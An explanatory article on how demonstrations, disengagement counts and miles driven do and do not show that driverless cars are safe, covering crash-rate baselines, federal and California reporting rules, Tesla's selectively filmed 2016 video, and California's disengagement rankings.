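# Public demonstrations, disengagement counts and miles driven as evidence that autonomous systems are safe

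## What a safety claim about a driverless car has to show

In a driverless car, software does all the driving and nobody in the vehicle has to take over. Under rules dating from 2014, California has allowed companies to test automated cars on public roads with a trained person at the wheel. Since 2018 it has also allowed tests with no driver. The largest operator there is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By September 2025 it was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Other companies sell cars that steer and brake for an owner who must keep watching the road.

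Developers who say their autonomous systems are safe have mostly offered three kinds of evidence: demonstrations, disengagement counts and miles driven. A demonstration is a film or staged drive showing one trip that the company chose. The company's test drivers and logs supply the disengagement count, which is how often the system or its human supervisor switched off the autonomous mode during a drive. Miles driven also come from the company's logs, and calculating a crash rate from them requires a count of crashes too.

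In each case the company whose product is being judged supplies the record. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a problem in its own right, because the operator usually holds the best data on mileage and failures and may also have a stake in the result. They don't dismiss operators' own studies, some of which nobody else could do, but they ask that operators publish their definitions and assumptions and that outsiders repeat the work where they can.

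### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system does all the driving, everywhere). The important boundary for judging safety evidence is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, explains that the person in the driver's seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals and their hands idle, but is not driving at Level 3 or above while the feature is on.

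The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, defines levels of driving automation in its crash-reporting rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system can steer or control speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can do both while the human stays fully engaged. Both levels count as driver assistance. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to be ready as long as the car stays within its operating limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

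The levels classify driving systems without grading them, so a bad Level 4 system is still Level 4. *Automated Driving*, SAE's own summary of an earlier version of the scheme, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and points out that one car can operate at different levels depending on which feature is on. The level also depends on what the developer is trying to build. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if it is meant to become one when mature, whether or not a safety operator is aboard.

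A Level 4 car can be on the road in supervised testing, with a test driver, or in driverless operation, without one. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who watches both the road and the system and can take over immediately. The California State Assembly briefing reports that companies testing in the state logged more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless.

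A safety result for one of these arrangements does not apply to the others, because the driver is different in each. With driver assistance, the crash rate depends on both the human and the system. A low rate might mean that the system is good, that its owners are attentive, or that they mostly use it where driving is easy. In supervised testing, a clean record also depends on both, because the test driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused. Driverless operation is the only arrangement without a human driver to prevent such crashes.

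Even then, humans may still be helping from a distance. California's rules separate a remote assistant, who can advise a stuck car or give it a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) complain in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that the federal crash data do not make this distinction. They also point out that driverless cars often travel empty. In about half of the Waymo crashes that they judged worth reporting to police, the Waymo car had no occupants who could be injured. That alone pushes its injury rate below a human driver's, regardless of how well it drives.

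### Miles, places and the human baseline

Two fleets could each have ten crashes in a year, with Fleet A driving one million miles and Fleet B driving five million. The miles driven are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity over which crashes could have happened. Dividing crashes by exposure gives the event rate, which is ten crashes per million miles for Fleet A and two for Fleet B. Someone choosing between the fleets could not see this difference from the crash counts alone.

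Published crash totals do not account for how much the cars drive. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies have reported 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021, probably because these are the states where the cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the federal data, warns that the agency has not adjusted the counts for miles or for anything else. The agency can't adjust them for miles because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles go. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it discloses its mileage voluntarily.

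Dividing crashes by miles is still not enough, because some miles are harder to drive than others. How hard they are depends on the system's operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather in which it is designed to drive. Suppose Fleet A works in a crowded city centre where human drivers have twelve crashes per million miles, and Fleet B works in quiet suburbs where they have one and a half. Fleet A crashes slightly less often than the human drivers around it and Fleet B crashes more often, even though Fleet B's crash rate is one-fifth of Fleet A's.

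A comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to cover similar driving conditions. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways between 2021 and 2024, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas happened on them. Teoh and colleagues therefore removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. They could not adjust for every difference in conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can calculate crash rates from those shares. They also warn that their results may not hold for other companies or for places Waymo has yet to enter.

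Such a comparison requires a human baseline, the crash rate of human drivers, but there is no single baseline. NHTSA counted 40,901 road deaths in the United States in 2023 over about 3.25 trillion vehicle miles, or one death per 79 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 2.4 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, excluding freeways, or one per 417,000 miles. Researchers calculated a baseline of one crash per 15,414 miles for human ride-hail drivers in the same city, for a comparison with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

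The two San Francisco figures differ by a factor of 27. Most of the gap probably comes from what counts as a crash, although ride-hail drivers are also not a representative sample of all drivers. When the ride-hail researchers counted only impacts at 5 mph or more, their figure became one per 85,027 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also criticises the researchers' choice of rate. They had a "high confidence" rate for a small part of the city but used a different, higher rate for the whole city, which makes human drivers look worse and robotaxis look better by comparison.

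Local reporting laws also affect the human baseline. Human drivers in Phoenix had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles, almost double the San Francisco rate. Arizona's damage threshold for a police report was $300, compared with $1,000 in California, so some of that difference may come from reporting rules.

The average human driver is a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with how people actually drive and also with how well a person could drive.

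### Three claims that run together

"Our car drives itself safely" can mean that the car can drive safely once, that it does so reliably, or that it is safer than a human driver in the same place. Each meaning requires different evidence, but people switch between them without noticing.

A demonstration is evidence that a system can complete a task once. This is useful, especially early in a technology's life, when people may doubt that the task is possible at all. Viewers go wrong when they take the film as a sample of ordinary performance. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases shown or counted differ systematically from those left out, and a company that releases its best run creates one, whether or not it means to mislead. A system that completes a certain route only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts, and the film of that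 run could look just like a film of a system that never fails.

Even if a company had made only one drive and so could not have selected the best one to show, thirty miles without a crash would be weak evidence of safety. At the San Francisco rate, an average human would complete those miles without a police-reported crash more than 99.99% of the time. A driver a hundred times worse would do so about 99.3% of the time, so the audience would have almost no chance of telling the two apart.

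To show that a system is reliable, a company has to define failure beforehand and count every attempt over a stated exposure and in a stated operating domain. Disengagement counts cover many miles and include things going wrong, but a disengagement is often a human decision. A cautious test driver will disengage more often than a bold one in the same car, and a company can lower its count by choosing easier roads. Lin and colleagues describe the general fault as a mismatch between the measurement and the capability, since a company can record an event accurately without measuring safety. California had long required these counts but dropped the requirement in 2026.

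The claim that a driverless car is safer than a human driver requires the most evidence. It needs crash rates for the system and for people, covering the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road in the same period. It also needs a great many miles, because serious crashes are rare. The research organisation RAND has published a well-known calculation of how many. In California, a developer of ordinary-sized cars must now complete 50,000 miles with test drivers before it can apply to test without them. An average San Francisco driver would be expected to have 0.12 police-reported crashes over that distance, and a driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 30% chance of having none. The requirement may screen out a very poor system, but 50,000 miles without a crash would not show that a car drives better than people do.

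Mileage alone is weak evidence for any of the three claims. A total such as ten million miles is only the denominator of a rate, so a reader also needs to know what happened during those miles and whether a person or the system was driving.

### Counting crashes on both sides

Even if a researcher accounts for differences in mileage, roads and years, the crash counts may not be comparable, because people and robotaxi companies report crashes under very different rules.

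Human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues that more than half of all US crashes in 2019 went unreported, as did about a third of those in which someone was hurt. Companies have had far less freedom to leave crashes out since June 2021, when NHTSA issued its Standing General Order. The order requires named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds after it was on, so a crash still counts if the system hands back control just before impact.

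For automated driving systems, the order at first covered almost any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues found reports of a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park and of others struck by a parking barrier. Several companies could report the same event, so the 1,692 records up to the end of 2024 represented only 977 separate incidents. Of the 736 that remained after further exclusions, they judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Comparing the raw federal count with police statistics for human drivers would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they were, because the federal count included nearly every scrape, while police statistics include perhaps half of crashes.

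The third amendment to the order, in force since 16 June 2025, narrowed this gap. A crash that involves only property damage is now generally reportable only if the damage exceeds $1,000. Under the NHTSA order, however, a crash below that threshold must still be reported if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The crashes no longer reported are mainly minor ones in which someone else hits the automated car. This category is large, since the automated car did not do the striking in 665 of the 736 earlier incidents. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rule, with no change in how the cars drive.

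A $1,000 threshold is not quite equivalent for automated and human-driven cars. Automated cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light impact that would cost an ordinary driver nothing may put an automated car over the threshold. The amendment also does not account for crashes that people never report.

Researchers have tried several ways to correct for crashes that human drivers don't report. Some add an estimate of these crashes to the human total, which assumes that they resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report. Others count only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag. Under-reporting is probably a smaller problem for these, but few cases are left to compare. A third method is to read each robotaxi crash report and judge whether a person would have called the police, which is slow and unavoidably subjective.

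The figures for driver assistance come from a different process. Makers of Level 2 systems must report only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag, or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and the maker may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner reports it. NHTSA notes that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

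Because no single count can show that a driverless car is safe, regulators have begun to ask for a safety case. The California DMV defines this as the manufacturer's "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence", that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Mileage and crash rates are only part of the argument, which must also cover how the company tests the system, trains its remote staff, maintains the fleet and investigates incidents. A safety case concerns one system and its stated use, and it need not show that the system is safer than a human driver or a rival's system. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that manufacturers must revise the case throughout the system's life, and that there is no single overarching safety standard for them to meet. Manufacturers must file a description of how their evidence supports the argument, but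 they do not have to submit all of the evidence to the state.

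## Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through the suburbs south of San Francisco while the man in the driver's seat did not touch the steering wheel. *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes nearly four minutes in which the car handles side streets, a highway and a car park flawlessly. In the opening text Tesla told viewers that the man was "only there for legal reasons", that he was doing nothing and that "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had needed "no human input at all" to drive through city streets, along a highway and into a parking space.

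When Tesla released the video in 2016, nobody could buy a car that did what it showed. Tesla was selling Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the owner was still the driver. But the company had just announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, with the software to follow in updates. It called the video "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Teslas", according to The Verge's *Tesla staged Autopilot demo video, says director of software*. A viewer could easily have concluded that the cars on sale could already do what the video showed.

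### How Tesla made the film

Tesla employees anonymously described the making of the film to the New York Times in 2021. Ashok Elluswamy was the first to do so on the record, when he testified in the summer of 2022 in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla had crashed with Autopilot on. Elluswamy was by then Tesla's director of Autopilot software. In 2016 he had been an engineer on the team and sat in the back seat during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

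A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal summarises Elluswamy's testimony. Musk had asked for a demonstration of the system's capabilities. The team picked a route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters, then in Palo Alto, and guided the car with 3D mapping of that route. Test drivers took over during trial runs. When the engineers tried to show the car parking itself with no driver, it crashed into a fence in Tesla's car park. The car in the film stopped at red lights and set off again on green, which customers' cars could not do. When the lawyer asked whether the film showed how Autopilot performed in a production car at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." Zeus News adds that the team needed several takes to get a run without an intervention.

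Many headlines in January 2023 called the film staged or faked, and The Verge reported that the car "was not actually driving itself". Elluswamy's published answers don't quite support The Verge's claim. A car can steer and brake itself while following a map that engineers prepared, and he did not describe anyone taking over during the take that Tesla released. Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* makes this argument in Tesla's defence, and it is probably right on this point.

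The statement about "legal reasons" is harder to defend. The law did require someone in the seat, but Tesla also needed a test driver there because the car could not reliably finish the route without one.

Mapping a route in advance is a legitimate way to build a self-driving car, but the resulting system can operate only on the roads on the map. Tesla's video showed that a specially prepared car could drive one route that the company had mapped, and viewers had no way of knowing about the mapping.

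The Autopian says that Tesla edited the film to remove a collision with a roadside barrier, while Electrek calls the film unedited. This dispute is fairly minor, because even an uncut film of the tenth take leaves out the other nine.

### The takeovers Tesla reported to California

Tesla had already given California some of the missing information. At the time, the state required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their autonomous miles and disengagements every year. Tesla's report for 2016 listed 550 miles and 182 disengagements, or about one every three miles. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way* and BloombergNEF all give these figures. Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* gives 168 disengagements for the same mileage, a similar rate of one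 every 3.3 miles.

The evidence that Tesla drove most of these miles for the filming is strong, though circumstantial. Consumer Watchdog reports that Tesla drove 96% of them, or about 528, over three rainy days in October, and that it was testing mainly to get footage for Autopilot advertisements. An unnamed source familiar with the programme told Electrek much the same, and Electrek noted that every car in the report was a Model X, the model in the film. Harris writes more cautiously that all but a handful of the disengagements came from four cars over one long weekend in October, "possibly" during the filming of a promotional video. None of the three quotes Tesla on the purpose of the drives. Elluswamy's later testimony about takeovers in trial runs is also consistent with this explanation, and it is unlikely that the company ran a separate programme of the same kind in the same month.

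If so, Tesla's film shows one drive with no takeovers, while its report to the state lists about 180 takeovers from the same few days. The report became public in February 2017. In its later article, Electrek treats this as a reason not to call the film misleading, since the facts had been public for years. But the film had been out for more than three months before the report became public, and few viewers were likely to look up a regulatory filing.

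According to BloombergNEF, Tesla told the state in its filing that there had been "no emergencies, accidents or collisions", but Elluswamy testified to a crash. Both statements can be true, because the filing covered public roads and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. The filing therefore included the takeovers but not the crash, and the film left out both.

The report shows that uninterrupted driving was unusual for this car, so the film was unrepresentative. The disengagement rate does not measure how dangerous the car was, however, since a test driver may have ended some takes only because they were already useless for filming.

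### The arithmetic of retakes

If a car completes a route only one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that thirty attempts all fail is 0.9^30, or about 0.04. A company that films thirty attempts therefore has a 96% chance of recording at least one successful run. If the car succeeds only one time in a hundred, the chance is still 26%.

Tesla's California figures allow a rough version of this calculation for the real case. If takeovers came at random, once every three miles on average, the car would finish a five-mile route without a takeover about one time in five, and a ten-mile route about one time in 27. These lengths are illustrative, as Electrek says only that the filmed drive was "a few miles". The 528 miles driven that October weekend would cover about 53 runs of a ten-mile route, giving an 86% chance of at least one run without a takeover. With a five-mile route,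 at least one such run would be almost certain.

The real takeovers were surely less evenly spread. They probably clustered at a few hard junctions, and the engineers may have corrected faults between takes, which would have made later runs go better. The calculation shows only that a car needing help every three miles could have produced a flawless film without trickery, within the mileage Tesla reported.

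How much a clean run proves depends on how the company came to show it. Suppose the company had announced one attempt in advance, promised to publish the result whatever happened, and succeeded. A car with a success rate below 5% would do this less than one time in twenty, so an observer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above 5%. Thirty successes in thirty announced attempts would be much stronger evidence. A car with a 90% success rate would manage that only about 4% of the time, so the observer could conclude with the same confidence that the true rate was above 90%.

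When a company keeps driving until it gets a clean run and publishes only that run, the film no longer supports even the 5% conclusion. With enough attempts, the team could have made the same film whether the car succeeded nine times in ten or one time in fifty. Viewers would have learned more about the car's reliability from a caption giving the take number than from the rest of the film. If the first clean run came on the second take, the car might be quite good, but if it came on the thirtieth, the success rate was very probably below 10%, because a better car would rarely have needed that many takes.

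A car that completed 90% of its trips without a failure would still be far too unreliable to drive unsupervised. A commuter who makes about ten trips a week would experience about one failure a week.

### A goal or a product

Tesla's defence is that the film was not meant to show what customers could buy. Elluswamy testified that its purpose was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Electrek accepts this defence and adds that the car did drive the route, with custom software and maps, and that by 2023 an ordinary customer's Tesla could do the same.

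This argument has some merit. Engineers build prototypes to find out whether something is possible, and a film of a prototype is a fair answer to someone who thinks it isn't. Musk understood how a prototype differs from a production system. Ten months earlier, responding to a hacker who had built his own self-driving car, he had told Fortune (2015) that "Demoware is easy; production software is hard", because the production version has to work on millions of different roads in every kind of weather.

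Tesla did not label the film as a prototype or a plan, and the film's opening text and Musk's tweet are both in the present tense. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports, based on internal emails, that Musk oversaw the film and dictated the opening text. If customers' cars could drive the route in 2023, Tesla predicted well, but buyers in 2016 needed to know what their cars could do at the time to decide how closely to watch the road.

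Courts have considered the same question, with mixed results. Jeremy Banner died in Florida in 2019 when his Model 3, with Autopilot on, drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the road. In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, relied partly on the video when he allowed Banner's family to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant for extreme wrongdoing. Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) reports that Scott wrote that the video showed scenarios similar to the one Banner faced, and that "Absent from this video is any indication that the video is aspirational".

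A Florida appeal court reversed Scott's ruling in February 2025. *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025) applies the rule that punitive damages in such a case require negligence as serious as manslaughter. The court found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its Level 2 features were likely to kill or badly injure people, and it gave weight to Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers. It did not discuss the film, so it left open whether Scott had interpreted it correctly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that argued the appeal for Tesla, describes the company's statements about Autopilot's future as "aspirational" and says they "have since proven true".

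The film came up again in a federal case over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon. In Key Largo in 2019, a Tesla hit a parked car, which then struck and killed her. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on and was reaching for his dropped phone. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes the film's opening text among the background facts and notes that Tesla staged segments of the film and crashed a car while making it. The order also notes that there is no evidence McGee ever saw the film. He testified that he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving hands-free.

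That gap matters to any claim that the film caused the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the main defect theories at trial were that Autopilot would switch on along roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 the jury found McGee mostly to blame and Tesla partly to blame, and awarded $243 million against the company (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge later refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026). The verdict addresses Tesla's conduct as a whole, and nobody can say how much the film contributed to it.

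California's regulator has acted on Tesla's marketing without basing its finding on the film. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. Of all these decisions, only Scott's drew a conclusion from the film, and that conclusion was not upheld on appeal.

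### Drives that counted their failures

A public demonstration of a self-driving car can be open about what the car can't do. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a converted minivan. They reported that the software had steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, which means people steered for the other 52 or so. They also reported that a human had worked the accelerator and brakes throughout. The result was impressive for 1995, and readers could see how far the car was from driving itself.

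In the same year, Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University Munich took VaMP, a Mercedes saloon with computer-controlled steering, throttle and brakes, on a roughly 1,000-mile trip between Munich and Denmark. The car drove itself for about 95% of the distance. Its longest stretch without human help was about 98 miles, but the average distance between interventions was only about 5.6 miles. Dickmanns gave both figures. A film of only the longest stretch would have shown the car driving itself more than seventeen times as far as it did on average.

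Both teams still chose their own roads, mostly motorways, and kept their own records. DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead set the courses itself for the races it organised between 2004 and 2007. The vehicles ran with nobody aboard, and everyone could see which ones failed. In 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. In 2005 five of 23 completed a 132-mile desert course, whose exact route the teams received only two hours before the start. In 2007 six of eleven finished a race through a mock town, where they shared the roads with one another and with cars driven by people.

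These races are better evidence than a company's film because their failures were published. Someone reading about the 2005 winner, Stanford University's Stanley, also learns that 18 other finalists didn't finish. There is still a selection effect, because people remember the winner. If each of 23 vehicles had only a 10% chance of finishing, there would be a 91% chance that at least one finished, and a news report about that one could make the technology look mature. A careful reader can avoid this mistake by checking the full list of results. But even the full list can't show that any vehicle was safe on a public road, since each ran the final only once, on a course closed to ordinary traffic.

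### The 2025 delivery and the coast-to-coast drives

In June 2025 Tesla had a new Model Y drive itself from the company's factory in Austin, Texas, to a customer's home, a trip of about half an hour that included a highway. Musk said nobody was in the car and no remote operator controlled it at any point. Tesla published a video of the drive.

If Musk's description is accurate, the Austin delivery is much stronger evidence than the 2016 film. Nobody in the car could rescue a bad run, and a failure could have meant a crash on a public highway, so Tesla must have had some confidence in the outcome. But that confidence doesn't measure how reliable the system was. Tesla's engineers could have rehearsed the route as often as they liked with a test driver aboard, and a film of the final drive doesn't include the rehearsals. The delivery proves that the system could complete a driverless trip across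 Austin. Taken alone, it supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5%, and even that assumes Tesla would have disclosed a failure.

In early 2017, according to BloombergNEF, Musk was promising an autonomous trip from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the year, but Tesla didn't deliver one. On the last day of 2025, a Tesla owner, David Moss, announced that his car had driven 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without a disengagement, including during parking. In January 2026, the writer and driver Alex Roy reported a drive of just over 3,000 miles from the Los Angeles area to New York, also without a disengagement.

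These drives used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is still a driver-assistance system, so each car had a human driver responsible for watching the road. The drives do show how far the technology had come since 2016, when Tesla's prototypes needed a takeover every three miles. A car with that takeover rate would have practically no chance of crossing the country without one.

Estimating the actual takeover rate is harder. When no event occurs over some distance, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the event rate at three divided by that distance. For Moss's drive, the limit is about one necessary takeover per 900 miles. But this limit holds only if he was the only person trying, or at least if nobody picked out his drive because it went well. Suppose instead that the system needs a takeover every 1,000 miles on average and that fifty owners attempt the crossing. Each has about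 a 6.5% chance of a clean run, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, and the public would hear about that drive.

An owner 2,000 miles into a record attempt also has a reason to leave the system on when he would normally take over. A count of zero disengagements therefore depends on the driver's willingness to take risks as well as on the software. Crashes are so much rarer than takeovers that one crossing without a crash is almost no evidence of how often the system would crash. An average San Francisco driver would cover Moss's distance without a police-reported crash more than 99% of the time.

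At least one failed attempt became public. In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego for Florida, filming as they went, and their car hit road debris after about 60 miles. Nobody knows how many other owners have tried, had to take over and never posted about it.

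## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 until April 2026, California required every company testing automated cars on its public roads to report disengagements. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports each year, and journalists used them to rank self-driving companies. The public knows about Tesla's 182 disengagements in 2016 only because of this requirement.

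### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted switching off the autonomous mode as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, switching it off counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. Switching the system off at the end of a test driver's shift did not count.

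Each report covered December through November. For every disengagement, the company listed the type of road, who or what had initiated it (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the cause in plain language. It also listed each car's autonomous miles by month. Companies did not have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had taken over, so a near-collision and a minor sensor fault each counted as one disengagement.

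Google's first report covered 424,331 miles on public roads, mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View, according to Automotive Fleet. When the software detected a failure and sounded an alert, the test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond. That average doesn't cover the harder case, in which the software makes a mistake without detecting it and the driver has to notice.

### The yearly ranking

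Each year the press ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which is a company's autonomous miles divided by its disengagements. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) described Google's lead as extreme. Google's project, by then called Waymo, had driven 97% of the miles in the 2016 reports, and its miles per disengagement were ten to a hundred times higher than any other company's. Matthews (2019), in *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif*, put Waymo first and Apple last for 2018. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, covered 29 companies and called the top two "the leaders in the clubhouse".

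Companies also publicised good results. Waymo (2019) presented its 2018 figure in a blog post with a chart, and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations. The last ranking, in the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, put Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, well ahead of Waymo. Nuro, a delivery and robotaxi developer, was far behind both.

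The table's figures come from Robohub for 2016, Waymo for 2017 and 2018, Claims Journal for 2019, Crowe for 2020, and Consumer Watchdog for 2024 and 2025.

| Year to November | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | about 5,000 |
| 2017 | Waymo | 5,595 |
| 2018 | Waymo | 11,017 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 13,219 |
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 2,044 |
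| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 |

Zoox drove more miles per disengagement than Waymo in 2025, and the gap was too large to be chance. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles. If takeovers come at random, that count is compatible with a long-run average of between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 3.3 million miles are compatible with about 16,600 to 22,400, so the two ranges don't overlap. The software might explain the gap, but so might the roads, the test drivers or the way each company counted disengagements.

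### Driving that the reports left out

The DMV published the last reports in February 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), says that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog's ranking probably covers only cars with a test driver aboard, because its 2025 mileages for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to 4.7 million, close to the year's 9 million test miles minus the 4.2 million driverless ones.

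The announcement also lists what companies could leave out, including tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Waymo's cars drove about six million miles on public roads in 2018, but only 1.2 million of those were in California. A company could improve its score by testing new software in Arizona and fixing the worst faults before bringing it to California. Another company might do its hardest testing in San Francisco and get a worse score for software that was just as good.

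The reporting rule applied only to systems at Level 3 and above, so it excluded driver assistance. Tesla did not have to report the times its customers took over from Autopilot.

The largest omission was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, an average of about 22 million a year. Even if Waymo had done all of the testing reported for the final year, the reports would have left out most of its driving.

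This omission can lower a company's score as its cars improve. Once a company trusts its software on certain streets, it can carry paying passengers there without test drivers, and those miles are no longer counted. The test drivers then work mainly on new areas, new vehicles or unfinished software, where they need to take over more often. Waymo's miles per disengagement were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2020, although by 2025 it was running a large driverless service in the state. The loss of its easier miles probably explains part of the drop, but the reports don't contain enough information to separate it from other causes.

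### Which takeovers counted

Each company decided for itself whether safe operation had "required" a takeover. It could decide afterwards, by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the rule changes it proposed in April 2025 says the new reports would include takeovers that a company judged unnecessary after running a simulation. This suggests that companies had been leaving them out.

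Simulating a takeover is a sensible way to find out whether it mattered. But the company has to assume how other road users would have behaved, and a small change in those assumptions could change the ranking. If Zoox had counted another 20 takeovers in 2025, fewer than two a month, its score would have halved.

A company could also lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads. Google's first miles were mostly suburban, while Cruise did much of its testing in San Francisco, where cars encounter far more cyclists, pedestrians and double-parked vans. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets.

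Test drivers also affect the score. Suppose two fleets run identical software with one real fault every 50,000 miles. Drivers in the cautious fleet make ten precautionary takeovers for each fault, so they disengage 11 times in 50,000 miles and the fleet scores about 4,500 miles per disengagement. Drivers in the bold fleet make one precautionary takeover for each fault, so their fleet scores 25,000. Judged by these scores, the bold fleet's software would seem much better. If its drivers kept to one precautionary takeover per 50,000 miles, its software could have ten times as many faults as the cautious fleet's and the two fleets would score the same.

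The cautious fleet may also be safer to share a road with. If its drivers catch 99% of the faults and the bold drivers catch 90%, the cautious drivers miss one fault every 5 million miles and the bold drivers miss one every 500,000.

In principle, the rule's definition solves this problem by excluding precautionary takeovers that safety did not require, so both fleets should score 50,000. But the company has to sort the one necessary takeover from the ten unnecessary ones. Each time it wrote a rule, the DMV had to choose between counting every takeover, which makes the result depend heavily on how nervous the drivers are, and counting only the necessary ones, which makes it depend on the company's judgement.

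Every disengagement also counted equally in the totals. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the software had mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. That shutdown and crash would add one to a company's total, the same as a takeover in which the driver avoided hitting anything.

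Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the reports that found large differences between manufacturers in reporting practices and operating conditions. They treat the rankings as an example of using compliance data for a comparison it was not designed to support.

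*California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 4brad blog post on the 2021 reports, argues that a company about to open a driverless service to the public was unlikely to do so if its cars were having a likely crash every 40,000 miles. If that is right, many of the disengagements that companies reported were far from being crashes.

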